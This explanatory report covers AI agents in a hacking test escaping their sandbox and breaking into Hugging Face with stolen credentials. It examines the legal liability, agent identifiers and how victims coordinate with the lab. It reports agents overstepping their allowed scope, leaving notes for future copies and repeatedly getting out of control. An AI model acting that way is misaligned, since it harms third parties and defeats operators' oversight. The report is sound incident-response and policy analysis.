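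On the other hand, an operator can often stop an agent centrally. Morris had no way to recall his worm, and analysts were still recording infection attempts in early December, a month after its release. OpenAI could block further runs of its hacking test on its own machines. The operator loses this control if an agent runs an open-weight model on computers it has taken over and can start new copies there. Responders would then have to find and clean every machine, as they do with a worm, while the agent changed its methods.

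All three worms are imperfect precedents on intent, because somebody chose to release each of them. A closer precedent for July 2026 dates from around 1980, when researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built the first programs called worms, to do useful work across several computers. They did not design the worms to break in, but Spafford notes that some "did 'get away' during the tests". The researchers had built in an emergency command to stop every copy, and it worked when they needed it. A laboratory testing agents needs a similar way to stop them that does not depend on their cooperation.

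Several lessons from the worms also apply to intrusions by AI agents. Responders don't need to attribute an intrusion before containing it. They do need known contacts at other organisations and a way to reach each other that doesn't depend on the affected network. Finally, they should not rely on a limit merely because the intruder's author or operator intended it, since both Morris's check for existing copies and OpenAI's sandbox failed.

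Investigators found Morris because he told friends what he had done and one of them let his initials slip. That is less likely to happen when an agent breaks in without instructions, since there may be no one with anything to confess, and its operator may not even know about the break-in. Investigators then have to rely on the kind of evidence that confirmed Morris's role, which was records kept where the program came from.

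## Legal fault when nobody ordered the intrusion

Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, and that was enough to convict him. A criminal case over the July 2026 intrusion would be difficult because OpenAI meant to keep its agents out of other people's computers, but the company might still have to pay for the damage or change how it runs its tests.

### Four states of mind

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws. The code ranks guilty states of mind from the most to the least blameworthy.

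| State of mind | Meaning | An operator in this state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the result | Tells its agent to break into Harrow |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result | Expects the agent to break into Harrow to finish its task, and starts it anyway |
| Recklessness | Knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it | Sees agents escaping the sandbox and restarts them without repairing it |
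| Negligence | Misses a serious risk that a reasonable person would notice | Never tests the sandbox or reads its alerts |

Unlike a negligent operator, a reckless one is aware of the risk. The Code requires a gross departure from reasonable behaviour in both cases. Civil courts, which decide who pays for harm, usually require only ordinary carelessness.

Different people in a company may each know only some of the relevant facts. One team at OpenAI, for example, knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders of the July repair did not. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat the combined knowledge of several employees as the bank's knowledge. This approach is controversial, and it works poorly for crimes that require intent, because combining what employees knew does not show that any of them wanted a break-in.

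### What the computer-crime statutes require

The broadest offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. Prosecutors would have to prove each of these elements.

Prosecutors could probably show that the access was unauthorised, because Hugging Face had not agreed to it and the agents used stolen credentials. It is less clear who "accessed" the machines. The agents issued the commands, but the Act applies to people and organisations, and an AI agent is legally neither. Prosecutors would argue that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face through its agents, since it started them, gave them their task and ran them on its own computers. That argument is reasonable, because a person who sends a robot to burgle a house has still committed burglary.

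The main obstacle for prosecutors is the word "intentionally". OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into the test's own targets, which OpenAI was entitled to attack. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the models were told to hack but were not told to leave the test environment. Many agents did note in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. But courts attribute intent to a company through the people who act for it, and prosecutors who relied on an agent's reasoning would be asking for a large extension of that rule.

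In August, Schneier on Security asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Act, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". But Morris released the worm on purpose, so it did not escape.

If an operator learned that its agent was inside somebody else's network and left it running, prosecutors could argue much more easily that the access was intentional. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. In June its staff had knowingly let a run continue, but the misuse they knew about then was of OpenAI's own package store.

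Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result in a different way. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so the section would cover someone who told an agent to break into whatever looked useful. The staff who started OpenAI's test caused computers to perform functions and wanted the agents to access programs. But they expected those programs to be the test's own targets, so they did not know that any access would be unauthorised.

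Both statutes apply recklessness only to the consequences of an intrusion. The American Act punishes someone who intentionally breaks in and recklessly causes damage. Section 3 of the British Act covers someone who recklessly impairs a computer, directly or by causing another to do it, and who knows that the act is unauthorised. An operator that knowingly takes a large risk that its agents will break in somewhere does not clearly commit any of these offences.

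This matters because recklessness is the most plausible criminal accusation against OpenAI. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post about the incident, raises the possibility of "criminal recklessness" because OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting such behaviour. Even if a prosecutor could prove recklessness, these two statutes would be a poor fit. Legislators could create an offence of recklessly releasing an agent, but laboratories would then have a strong reason not to publish reports like OpenAI's August account, because the reports could become evidence against their own staff.

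### What became of Hugging Face's report

*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment a week after Hugging Face announced it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The outcome of the report is not publicly known. By early December 2026, no criminal charges had been announced, and Hugging Face had not said publicly whether it had withdrawn its complaint.

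Clement Delangue's belief that OpenAI had no malicious intent does not rule out a prosecution. In the United States, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a victim cannot stop them by withdrawing a complaint. The basic access offence also doesn't require malice, so somebody who breaks in out of curiosity commits it too. But prosecutors would have trouble proving a case without Hugging Face's logs and witnesses, and they would be less inclined to bring one when the victim is friendly towards the accused.

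TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Delangue has also chosen not to sue. He instead asked OpenAI to release complete records of the agents' activity and provide $100 million worth of computing power. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* says the computing power was for cyber defence. A lawsuit would have given Hugging Face a way to compel OpenAI to produce records, but OpenAI can refuse a public request.

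The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims to sue, for instance if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, and they generally have two years to do so. But the victim still has to prove a violation, which raises the problem of intent again, and the Act excludes claims for negligent design of software. A victim whose complaint is that an operator was careless has to rely on other law.

### Ways to hold an operator responsible

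#### The agent as an instrument

The simplest approach is to treat the agent as a tool and its actions as the operator's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly. LASST, an AI safety group, took a similar position in September 2026 when it sued OpenAI to stop the company's agents from hacking again, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

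This approach works well for a directed agent, because the operator supplies the intent and the agent carries it out. For an uninstructed agent, it connects the operator to the break-in but doesn't show that the operator did anything wrong. Similarly, a carpenter hasn't assaulted anyone if the head flies off their hammer and hits a passer-by.

A comparison with employees is somewhat more useful. Employers often have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer had forbidden the conduct. By analogy, an operator would have to pay when its agent breaks into a system to finish an assigned task. But an employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the same conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done it, which is close to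 the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose.

#### Negligent containment

A negligence claim concerns the operator's own conduct. The victim must show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Much of the argument would be about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and an operator running such a test should expect some agents to find weaknesses in the sandbox too. That makes it harder for the company to defend itself by pointing out that even the maker of the package store didn't know about the weakness its agents escaped through.

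OpenAI reports two earlier warning signs besides the alerts in May, June and July. It says that on 8 May an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, and that on 13 May another used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. OpenAI may have discovered both only in its later investigation. If so, they show what better monitoring could have caught, but not that anyone knowingly ignored them.

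The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle for the victim than foreseeability. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face's responders had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. A court might treat tampered machines as damaged property, but the cost of investigating copied files is harder to classify.

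In July there was also no settled standard for a secure sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA did not publish their voluntary advice until October, but the victim of a later intrusion could use it as evidence of what a reasonable operator does.

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the person responsible for a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes even if they took reasonable care. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner had to pay after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply similar rules to blasting and keeping wild animals. An agent that escapes from a hacking test resembles the reservoir water, since in both cases someone created a hazard for their own purposes and it escaped.

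Such a rule would help Harrow greatly. Harrow would have to prove that the operator's agent broke in and caused a loss, but not that the sandbox was badly designed, which it could hardly prove without the operator's records. However, courts have mostly limited these rules to physical harm or, in England, to harm to land, so they might not extend them to computer intrusions.

The other objection is that strict liability could discourage useful safety tests. A laboratory that tests how dangerous its model is would take on a legal risk that a laboratory without such tests avoids. That is a real drawback, but a careful laboratory should have fewer escapes and so pay less in damages. The case for strict liability is strongest when an operator deliberately turns off a model's safeguards, because the operator has chosen to increase the danger and outsiders have no say in the decision. The case is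 weaker when a small data company rents an ordinary agent and gives it a vague task.

#### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. We hold people responsible for a machine when they know enough about it to control it. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its makers and operators cannot fully predict what it will do. When they cannot predict its actions, they lack the control that would make it fair to blame them. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

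The weakness of this argument is that people can foresee a kind of harm without predicting the particular act. Somebody who knew that agents were getting round their limits could have predicted that they might do it again, even though nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that an agent would use a malicious dataset to enter Hugging Face on 11 July. Similarly, a dog owner can have a duty to mend the fence without knowing whom the dog will bite. People can also be at fault for choosing to run a system whose behaviour they cannot predict.

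Matthias's gap is more convincing when a careful operator's agent breaks in without warning signs. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but Harrow still has a repair bill. Legislators can make the operator pay it, or require insurance, without claiming that the operator did wrong. The gap is therefore harder to close in criminal law, where punishment normally implies blame, than in civil law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

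On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two civil laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law requires California to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face.

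Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring, and that it ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said at a press conference, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

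According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases that held health information, and accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. The figure of 80 supports the claim that escapes were a recurring problem but gives little indication of how serious most of them were. Foreseeability also depends on how many happened before July and who knew about them then.

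California still has to prove these allegations, and at least one is imprecise. The complaint states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August account instead starts with its own internal alert on 19 July. The error does little harm to California's case, because OpenAI was still slow to recognise its own agents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. If every laboratory has the problem, suing only one may be unfair, but future escapes are also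 easier to foresee.

The nuisance claim may be the harder one to win, because the July attack mainly harmed one company and its users. California responds that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks restitution and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court also counted misleading statements as separate violations. The orders could matter more than the money because they might give a court continuing power over how OpenAI tests its models.

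### A proposal to make developers liable

The SAFE AI Act would address the problem more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. A victim such as Hugging Face would not have to show that anyone ordered the break-in. As of 4 December 2026, the proposal was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

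The law's effect would depend on its final wording. It would work much like negligence if developers could escape liability by showing they had taken reasonable care, and would otherwise be a form of strict liability. Congress would also have to decide whether the cost of an investigation counts as harm.

A rule aimed at developers fits the July incident well because OpenAI was both developer and operator. At Harrow, a small data company set the task and a laboratory developed the model. Making the laboratory pay would give Harrow a richer defendant and encourage safer models, but the data company would have less reason to write clear limits. With an open-weight model, the developer might have to pay for harm caused by an agent it could neither see nor stop. Dividing the cost by what each party controlled would be fairer, though Harrow might then have to sue both.

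### What a victim should preserve

Harrow doesn't need to choose a legal theory in the first week, but it can lose evidence in that week that any theory would need. Its legal deadlines for reporting a breach may also apply while fault is undecided.

| What Harrow should keep | What it may help to prove |
|---|---|
| Original logs and copies of disks and memory, with a record of who handled them | How the agent got in, and what it read or changed |
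| Access settings and terms of use from the day of the intrusion | That nobody had authorised the access |
| Scripts and notes that the agent left | What task the agent was pursuing |
| Staff hours, invoices and cancelled bookings | How much the intrusion cost |
| Every message to and from the operator, with exact times | When the operator knew, and whether it let the agent continue |

Harrow should start recording staff hours on the first night, because loss under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act includes the reasonable cost of responding, assessing damage and restoring systems. People are bad at reconstructing those hours months later.

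Most of the evidence about the operator's state of mind is outside Harrow's reach. Once Harrow knows who the operator is, its lawyer should ask the operator and the model provider in writing to preserve the agent's task, standing instructions and transcripts, the sandbox settings, and any earlier alerts with the names of those who saw them. Fifteen state attorneys general made a similar request to OpenAI on 3 August. Their request covered all potentially relevant documents and data, and they also asked OpenAI not to punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful activities (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They specifically included any notes that the agent had left "for future versions of itself" (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

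Harrow should send its letter the same day it identifies the operator. Many companies delete old logs automatically, and a small data company that doesn't know its agent broke in has no reason to turn the deletion off.

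## Research scanners and the identification of automated traffic

Harrow can send that letter only if it can find the operator. This is often easy when the automated visitor is a research scanner. Researchers and security companies constantly scan the whole internet, and many of them publish who they are, what they are doing and how to make them stop. Engineers are now trying to give AI agents a similar way to identify themselves.

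### How defenders came to tolerate scanning

An internet-wide scan sends a small message to every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two numbering systems, to see which machines answer. Earlier scans had taken up to three months. In 2013 a team at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a free tool that could check every address for one type of service from a single computer in about 44 minutes.

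The owner of a scanned machine sees an unexplained contact from a stranger, which is also how many break-ins begin. ZMap's developers could not ask billions of owners for permission, so they published conventions that make a scan easy to understand and refuse. A well-behaved scanner does the following:

- It uses stable addresses whose registered names identify the project.
- It puts a web page at those addresses that explains the purpose of the scan.
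- It gives a contact and promptly leaves out anyone who asks.
- It sends no more traffic than the research needs.
- It does not exploit weaknesses or enter protected systems.

ZMap's developers ran about 200 scans in a year and heard from 145 recipients. Most reported a possible infection or politely asked to be excluded, but 15 threatened legal action or retaliation. According to the abstract of a 2013 talk on ZMap, listed by InfoconDB, somebody mistook the scans for an Iranian attack on American banks, and the FBI visited the researchers.

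Scanning also became useful to the people being scanned. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) lists Censys, a company that maintains a searchable index of internet-connected machines, and the non-profit Shadowserver among ZMap's users. Several governments use such data to warn organisations about exposed systems. Censys and Shadowserver follow similar conventions.

Durumeric and colleagues still consider the 2013 conventions sound. They also recommend that researchers first test a scan on their own systems, because some harmless connections appear in logs as failed logins, and check whether existing data would do. The conventions are voluntary, and the team accepts that some research, such as tracking a particular attacker, may work better if the scanner doesn't identify itself.

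Until early 2024, ZMap also put the number 54321 in the same field of every message by default, so defenders could recognise the tool. They could infer little from the number about who was using ZMap or why. Most ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, but at least two botnets had also adopted it.

### Benign, malicious and unknown

Few security teams have time to investigate every scanner, so many look up the scanner's address with a service such as GreyNoise. According to the security news outlet Risky Business, GreyNoise runs sensors that record unsolicited traffic, then classifies the addresses that sent it.

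GreyNoise labels an address "benign" if it knows that a legitimate organisation or individual operates it, has judged that operator not to be malicious, and finds some way to opt out. It labels any other address "malicious" if it has seen harmful activity from it, and "unknown" if it has not. GreyNoise later added a fourth label, "suspicious".

GreyNoise labels a scanner benign because of who runs it, regardless of what it does. A benign scanner can try to log in to a stranger's machine with "admin" as the username and password and keep its label, while an unidentified address that did the same would be labeled malicious. This policy is looser than ZMap's conventions, though GreyNoise periodically reviews its benign scanners and can withdraw the label.

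A label can also lower the priority of an alert. GreyNoise recommends slightly reducing the priority even for a malicious address, because an intruder that probes everybody is probably not targeting a particular company. This works less well for agents, because an agent that finds victims in an existing index, as in Unit 42's July case, doesn't need to scan the internet, and GreyNoise's sensors may never record its address.

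### The Internet Census of 2012

A year before ZMap, an anonymous researcher scanned the internet using other people's machines. The researcher's own account, *Internet Census 2012*, describes a program that logged in to home routers and television boxes with default passwords such as "root", then scanned from those devices. It ran on about 420,000 of them.

The researcher took many precautions. The program ran at the lowest priority, changed no passwords and disappeared when the device restarted. It skipped rare types of device to avoid disturbing industrial equipment, and it ignored the traffic passing through the routers. It also left a file on each device with an explanation and a contact address, but people who received the scans saw only traffic from a stranger's router and could not see the file.

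Besides scanning, the researcher used this access to temporarily block the login route of Aidra, a malicious program that was spreading through the same devices. This probably did more good than harm, but as with the Welchia worm, the owners had not consented.

In *Carna Botnet Scans*, CAIDA, an internet research centre in California, checked whether the Carna botnet's internet census had really happened. CAIDA monitors a large block of unused addresses, where any traffic is unsolicited. A rise in probes there between April and September 2012 matched the researcher's published logs. This let CAIDA confirm the scans independently, but the traffic did not identify the person behind them.

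Rapid7's *internet census 2012 thoughts* (2013) described the census as a rare case of somebody hijacking devices "with good intentions", but a Rapid7 researcher told SecurityWeek that the method was "highly illegal in most countries". Both judgements are reasonable. The person who ran the census seems to have wanted data and fun, and tried to avoid damage, but knowingly entered hundreds of thousands of machines without permission. The argument that the research required hijacking devices became much weaker when ZMap achieved similar speeds from one computer.

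A router's owner who found the explanatory file should still have removed the program and changed the password, which anyone else could have used.

### What carries over to agents

Some of the scanning conventions would work for agents with little change. NIST, NSA and CISA already advise operators to send agents' traffic through a monitored gateway. An operator could give that gateway fixed addresses, a web page and a contact who can be reached at any hour.

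Other conventions need adapting for agents, which choose their own steps. A scanner's operator can describe in advance what it will do because it sends much the same message to everyone, but an agent's operator can describe only the task and the limits, and cannot promise that the agent will keep to them.

A ban on logging in would also be too strict, because many agents have to use their customers' accounts. A better rule is that agents may use an account only with its owner's permission. This would prohibit using a leaked password, even if it worked.

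### Proposed identifiers for agents

A network address is a poor way to identify an agent, because many customers of a cloud company may share or reuse the same addresses. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. It compares these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about that aircraft model.

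*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that such identifiers could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it, and could come with an "agent card" containing further information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers could help in incident response. An operating system numbers each running program so that an administrator can stop one without stopping the rest, and an agent's identifier could make it possible to stop a single agent in the same way.

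Victims and operators need different kinds of identifier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, from local ones, which work only within one organisation's systems. If the data company's agent visited Harrow, a global identifier would lead Harrow to the data company, which could match that identifier to a local one and find the right session and transcript.

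Somebody also has to issue the identifiers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours having agents' systems generate them cryptographically, so that no central provider has to guarantee they are unique. This avoids dependence on one company, but a unique identifier is of little use to Harrow unless it leads to somebody who can stop the agent.

#### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a more limited scheme that some companies already use. It identifies the service that sends a request, and not necessarily the individual agent. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, gives an introduction, and Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the technical details. It works as follows:

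1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs parts of the request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can record the web address and decide how to treat the request.

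Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, and Major works at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, adopted their proposal as a draft on 1 September 2026. The draft is not yet a standard, and this version expires in March 2027.

Adoption of request signing is still patchy. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Meta began signing some of its agent's requests around 12 October, without announcing it. By the end of the month, few of the agent's requests were signed.

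A signature for a whole agent service does not distinguish between the many people who may use it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a loss of visibility, because a website sees the intermediary but not the person behind it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one remedy, a scrambled user number called a Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against one account without blocking everyone else who uses the agent. A coalition that has not named its members is taking work on agent identity to the IETF.

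### What a signature proves

Suppose Harrow finds signed requests in its logs, and the data company's web address published the matching key.

| What Harrow wants to know | What a valid signature establishes |
|---|---|
| Who signed the request? | Somebody who held a key published at that web address |
| Who was running the agent? | Nothing for certain, but the address gives Harrow somebody to ask |
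| What had the operator told the agent to do? | Nothing |
| Did the agent have permission? | Nothing |
| Has anyone altered the content sent with the request? | Nothing, unless the signature also covers a digest (a short fingerprint) of that content |

A signature therefore helps answer only some of the questions about who is behind a request, and none about intent. Directed, hijacked and uninstructed agents could all send requests with equally valid signatures. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares the scheme to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

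Even the first row of the table needs care, because somebody may have copied a request or stolen the key. If a signature covers only the name of the website, anyone who obtains the request can reuse its signature on other requests to that site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and advise operators to sign more of the request. A stolen key is worse, because the thief can sign new requests. The operator can remove the public key from its web address, but a website with a saved copy may go on accepting the stolen key until it next checks.

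Harrow should save the complete signed request, the public key and the time it fetched the key. Operators replace their keys regularly, so Harrow may be unable to check an old signature if it saved only the key's web address.

### Agents that carry no identifier

The July agents show why signatures cannot be the main defence. They attacked Hugging Face from other people's machines and accounts, so that traffic would not have carried a signature added at OpenAI's gateway. If one of those people had been signing requests, the agents might have been able to use that person's key, and Hugging Face would have suspected the wrong party.

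Meunier and Major designed the scheme for honest software that wants websites to recognise it. They warn that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since most ordinary requests have none. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) is stricter about agents that declare themselves: "No signature, no entry." But Loosemore accepts that an agent working through a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer, and therefore also recommends limits on actions, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation. Harrow could require a second person's approval before anyone exports the whole customer database, which would help against a thief as well as an agent.

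A trusted identity can also make defenders less careful. An intruder who took over a scanner that GreyNoise considers benign could benefit from its label, at least until GreyNoise noticed. The visitor can also be who it appears to be, as in the hacking test that OpenAI's responders let continue in June. Harrow can use a label to decide which scans to ignore, but it should investigate any successful login it did not authorise, whoever it came from.

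Identifiers can still be useful even though, as these objections show, they will miss some of the most dangerous agents. An agent can exceed its limits while still using its operator's normal connection, as OpenAI's agents did in May when they used leaked credentials on Hugging Face through OpenAI's own web cache. If the cache had signed its outgoing requests, Hugging Face could have traced them to OpenAI as soon as it had a reason to look. The signature would not have alerted Hugging Face to the intrusion, because the credentials were valid.

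Even in the July intrusion, the agents accidentally left a kind of identifier, the name of an OpenAI server. Operators could make such clues more common and much easier to interpret.

A laboratory could go further and sign its test traffic with a separate key. Meunier and Major recommend that operators use different keys for agents they want to tell apart. A victim that found the test key in its logs would know to consider an escaped evaluation. The victim would still need an abuse contact at the laboratory who could find the test and stop it.

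## Working with the laboratory that runs the agent

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional file-storage firm, finds a laboratory's test key in its logs and reaches someone there. Larkfield can see what the agent did to its systems, while the laboratory can see what task the agent was given and can turn the agent off.

| | Larkfield holds | The laboratory holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Logs of logins, opened files and outgoing traffic | Run records, with each command and its result |
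| **Purpose** | What the intruder looked for and passed over | The task, the standing instructions and the agent's written reasoning |
| **Identity** | Addresses, files and other indicators of compromise | The model, the harness and the name of whoever started the run |
| **Stolen material** | A list of credentials the agent could have read | Any copies the agent saved or gave to other agents |
| **Control** | Its own accounts and machines | The run itself, and others like it |

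Some evidence will be missing from both columns because it is on third-party systems that the agent used during the intrusion. In July 2026, these included a customer's application on Modal and an account at a software-package platform.

### The exchange, step by step

#### Contact

Larkfield's first message to the laboratory can be short. It needs the times of the activity, the addresses involved, a sentence on what the intruder did, and a phone number that somebody answers at night. Larkfield doesn't have to show that the laboratory is responsible.

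It is better for Larkfield to ask whether the laboratory had any agents running at those times that could reach the internet, because somebody can look that up. If Larkfield asks whether the laboratory knows of an incident, an honest employee may say no, as OpenAI's staff presumably would have on 17 July.

Larkfield should also avoid any channel the intruder might be reading. The July agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so a plan discussed there would not have been safe.

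#### Proof of identity

A thief could pose as the laboratory to get a list of Larkfield's stolen credentials, or pose as Larkfield to get a transcript describing how to break in. Each side should call the other back on a number it found independently. Each can also ask the other to put a short code on its official website, which shows that the person on the phone has some control over the site. The code proves little if the intruder may control Larkfield's website, so calling back is still necessary.

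#### Preservation

The laboratory should suspend automatic deletion before anyone starts comparing evidence, because the comparison could take days. It should keep the records that Larkfield's lawyer will request, as well as the exact version of the model and the harness. Investigators may later want to run the agent again under slightly different conditions, which they can't do with only a transcript. Larkfield has to keep its own evidence too, including anything that makes its security look bad.

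#### Comparison of indicators

Larkfield should replace its stolen credentials before it discusses them, so that a leaked list does no further harm. It can then send the laboratory a fingerprint of each old credential, which is a short code computed from the credential. The same credential always produces the same code, but recovering a long random key from its code is practically impossible. Fingerprints don't hide IPv4 network addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer can try them all.

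Each side should write down its findings before it sees the other's. Otherwise an investigator who knows what the answer should be may accept a poor match. Larkfield can also mix a few invented entries into its list. If the laboratory reports a match with one of those, something is wrong with its search.

Matching timestamps are often the most persuasive evidence. Suppose the run records contain three requests to Larkfield, and Larkfield's logs show a similar request within two seconds of each. If Larkfield receives such requests at random about once every ten minutes, the chance that an unrelated one falls in a given four-second window is about 1 in 150. The chance that this happens in all three windows is about 1 in 3.4 million. This calculation fails if the requests come from a program that runs on a schedule. Somebody must also check first that the two companies' clocks agree.

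A failure to find a match is much weaker evidence. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. When a laboratory says it found nothing, a model may therefore have done the search. Larkfield should ask which runs and dates the search covered, and whether a person checked any of it.

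#### Shutdown

If the agent may still be active, the laboratory should pause every run that could be responsible without waiting for the comparison to finish. Pausing an unrelated run wastes some computing time, but Larkfield could lose another database if the responsible run continues. Pausing is also better than immediate deletion because it leaves the agent's working files in place.

Stopping the run doesn't remove the programs and keys that the agent has left behind, so both sides should carry on with their clean-up.

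#### Confirmation

If the laboratory says only "We have shut it down", that is too vague for Larkfield to relax its defences. OpenAI's staff said much the same in July, six days before another copy turned up. Larkfield should ask for a written statement of which models and runs the laboratory stopped, when it stopped them, how it looked for others and what internet access remains. It should ask again a week later. In the meantime, Larkfield can watch for use of its old credentials, which would suggest that somebody still has them.

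#### A joint account

Finally, the two companies can combine their records into one timeline that shows which side supplied each entry. They should leave disagreements visible. For example, Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records for 9 July appear to differ by several hours, and listing both times would be better than agreeing on one in the middle. Each company should also remain free to publish its own account, so that the more cautious one can't block the other from publishing.

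### When a customer is the operator

Harrow, the dental software firm, has a harder job. Its intruder was an agent that a small data company had started, using a model rented from a cloud business. The model provider's address might not appear in Harrow's logs, because the commands came from the data company's harness. Harrow would probably have to start with whoever hosts the address it can see and hope that this leads to the data company.

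If Harrow does guess the right provider, the provider may be able to search its usage records for Harrow's web address, because the agent's commands passed through the model as text. But that means searching other customers' conversations because a stranger asked. The provider should search only after checking that the request really comes from Harrow, and should limit the search to a few days.

The safest order for the provider is to preserve the records, suspend the account and then contact the customer. A criminal who is warned may delete the harness's logs. An honest data company, however, may not know that anything is wrong, and a sudden suspension could stop work its own customers depend on. The suspension should keep the agent from planning new steps unless the operator switches to another model, but it will not remove a program already running on Harrow's server.

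The provider's contracts and local privacy law may forbid it from telling Harrow the customer's name, but it can still pass the customer a message. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets government investigators require certain communications providers to keep records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while the investigators seek a court order. It isn't settled how far the Act covers an AI company's records, but it gives Harrow another reason to involve the police early.

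Once everyone is talking, the data company will probably tell Harrow that the model misbehaved, and the provider will probably say that the data company gave it poor instructions. Each has an interest in its own explanation. To choose between them, Harrow needs the instructions the data company gave the model and the provider's usage records, and neither company's summary is a good substitute.

### Witness, possible defendant and helper

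A laboratory that ran the agent has a more serious conflict of interest. It is the main witness to what the agent did, it may have to pay for the damage, and the victim needs its help to finish the clean-up. An engineer at the laboratory may want to send Larkfield the whole transcript immediately, while the laboratory's lawyers point out that it could become evidence in court.

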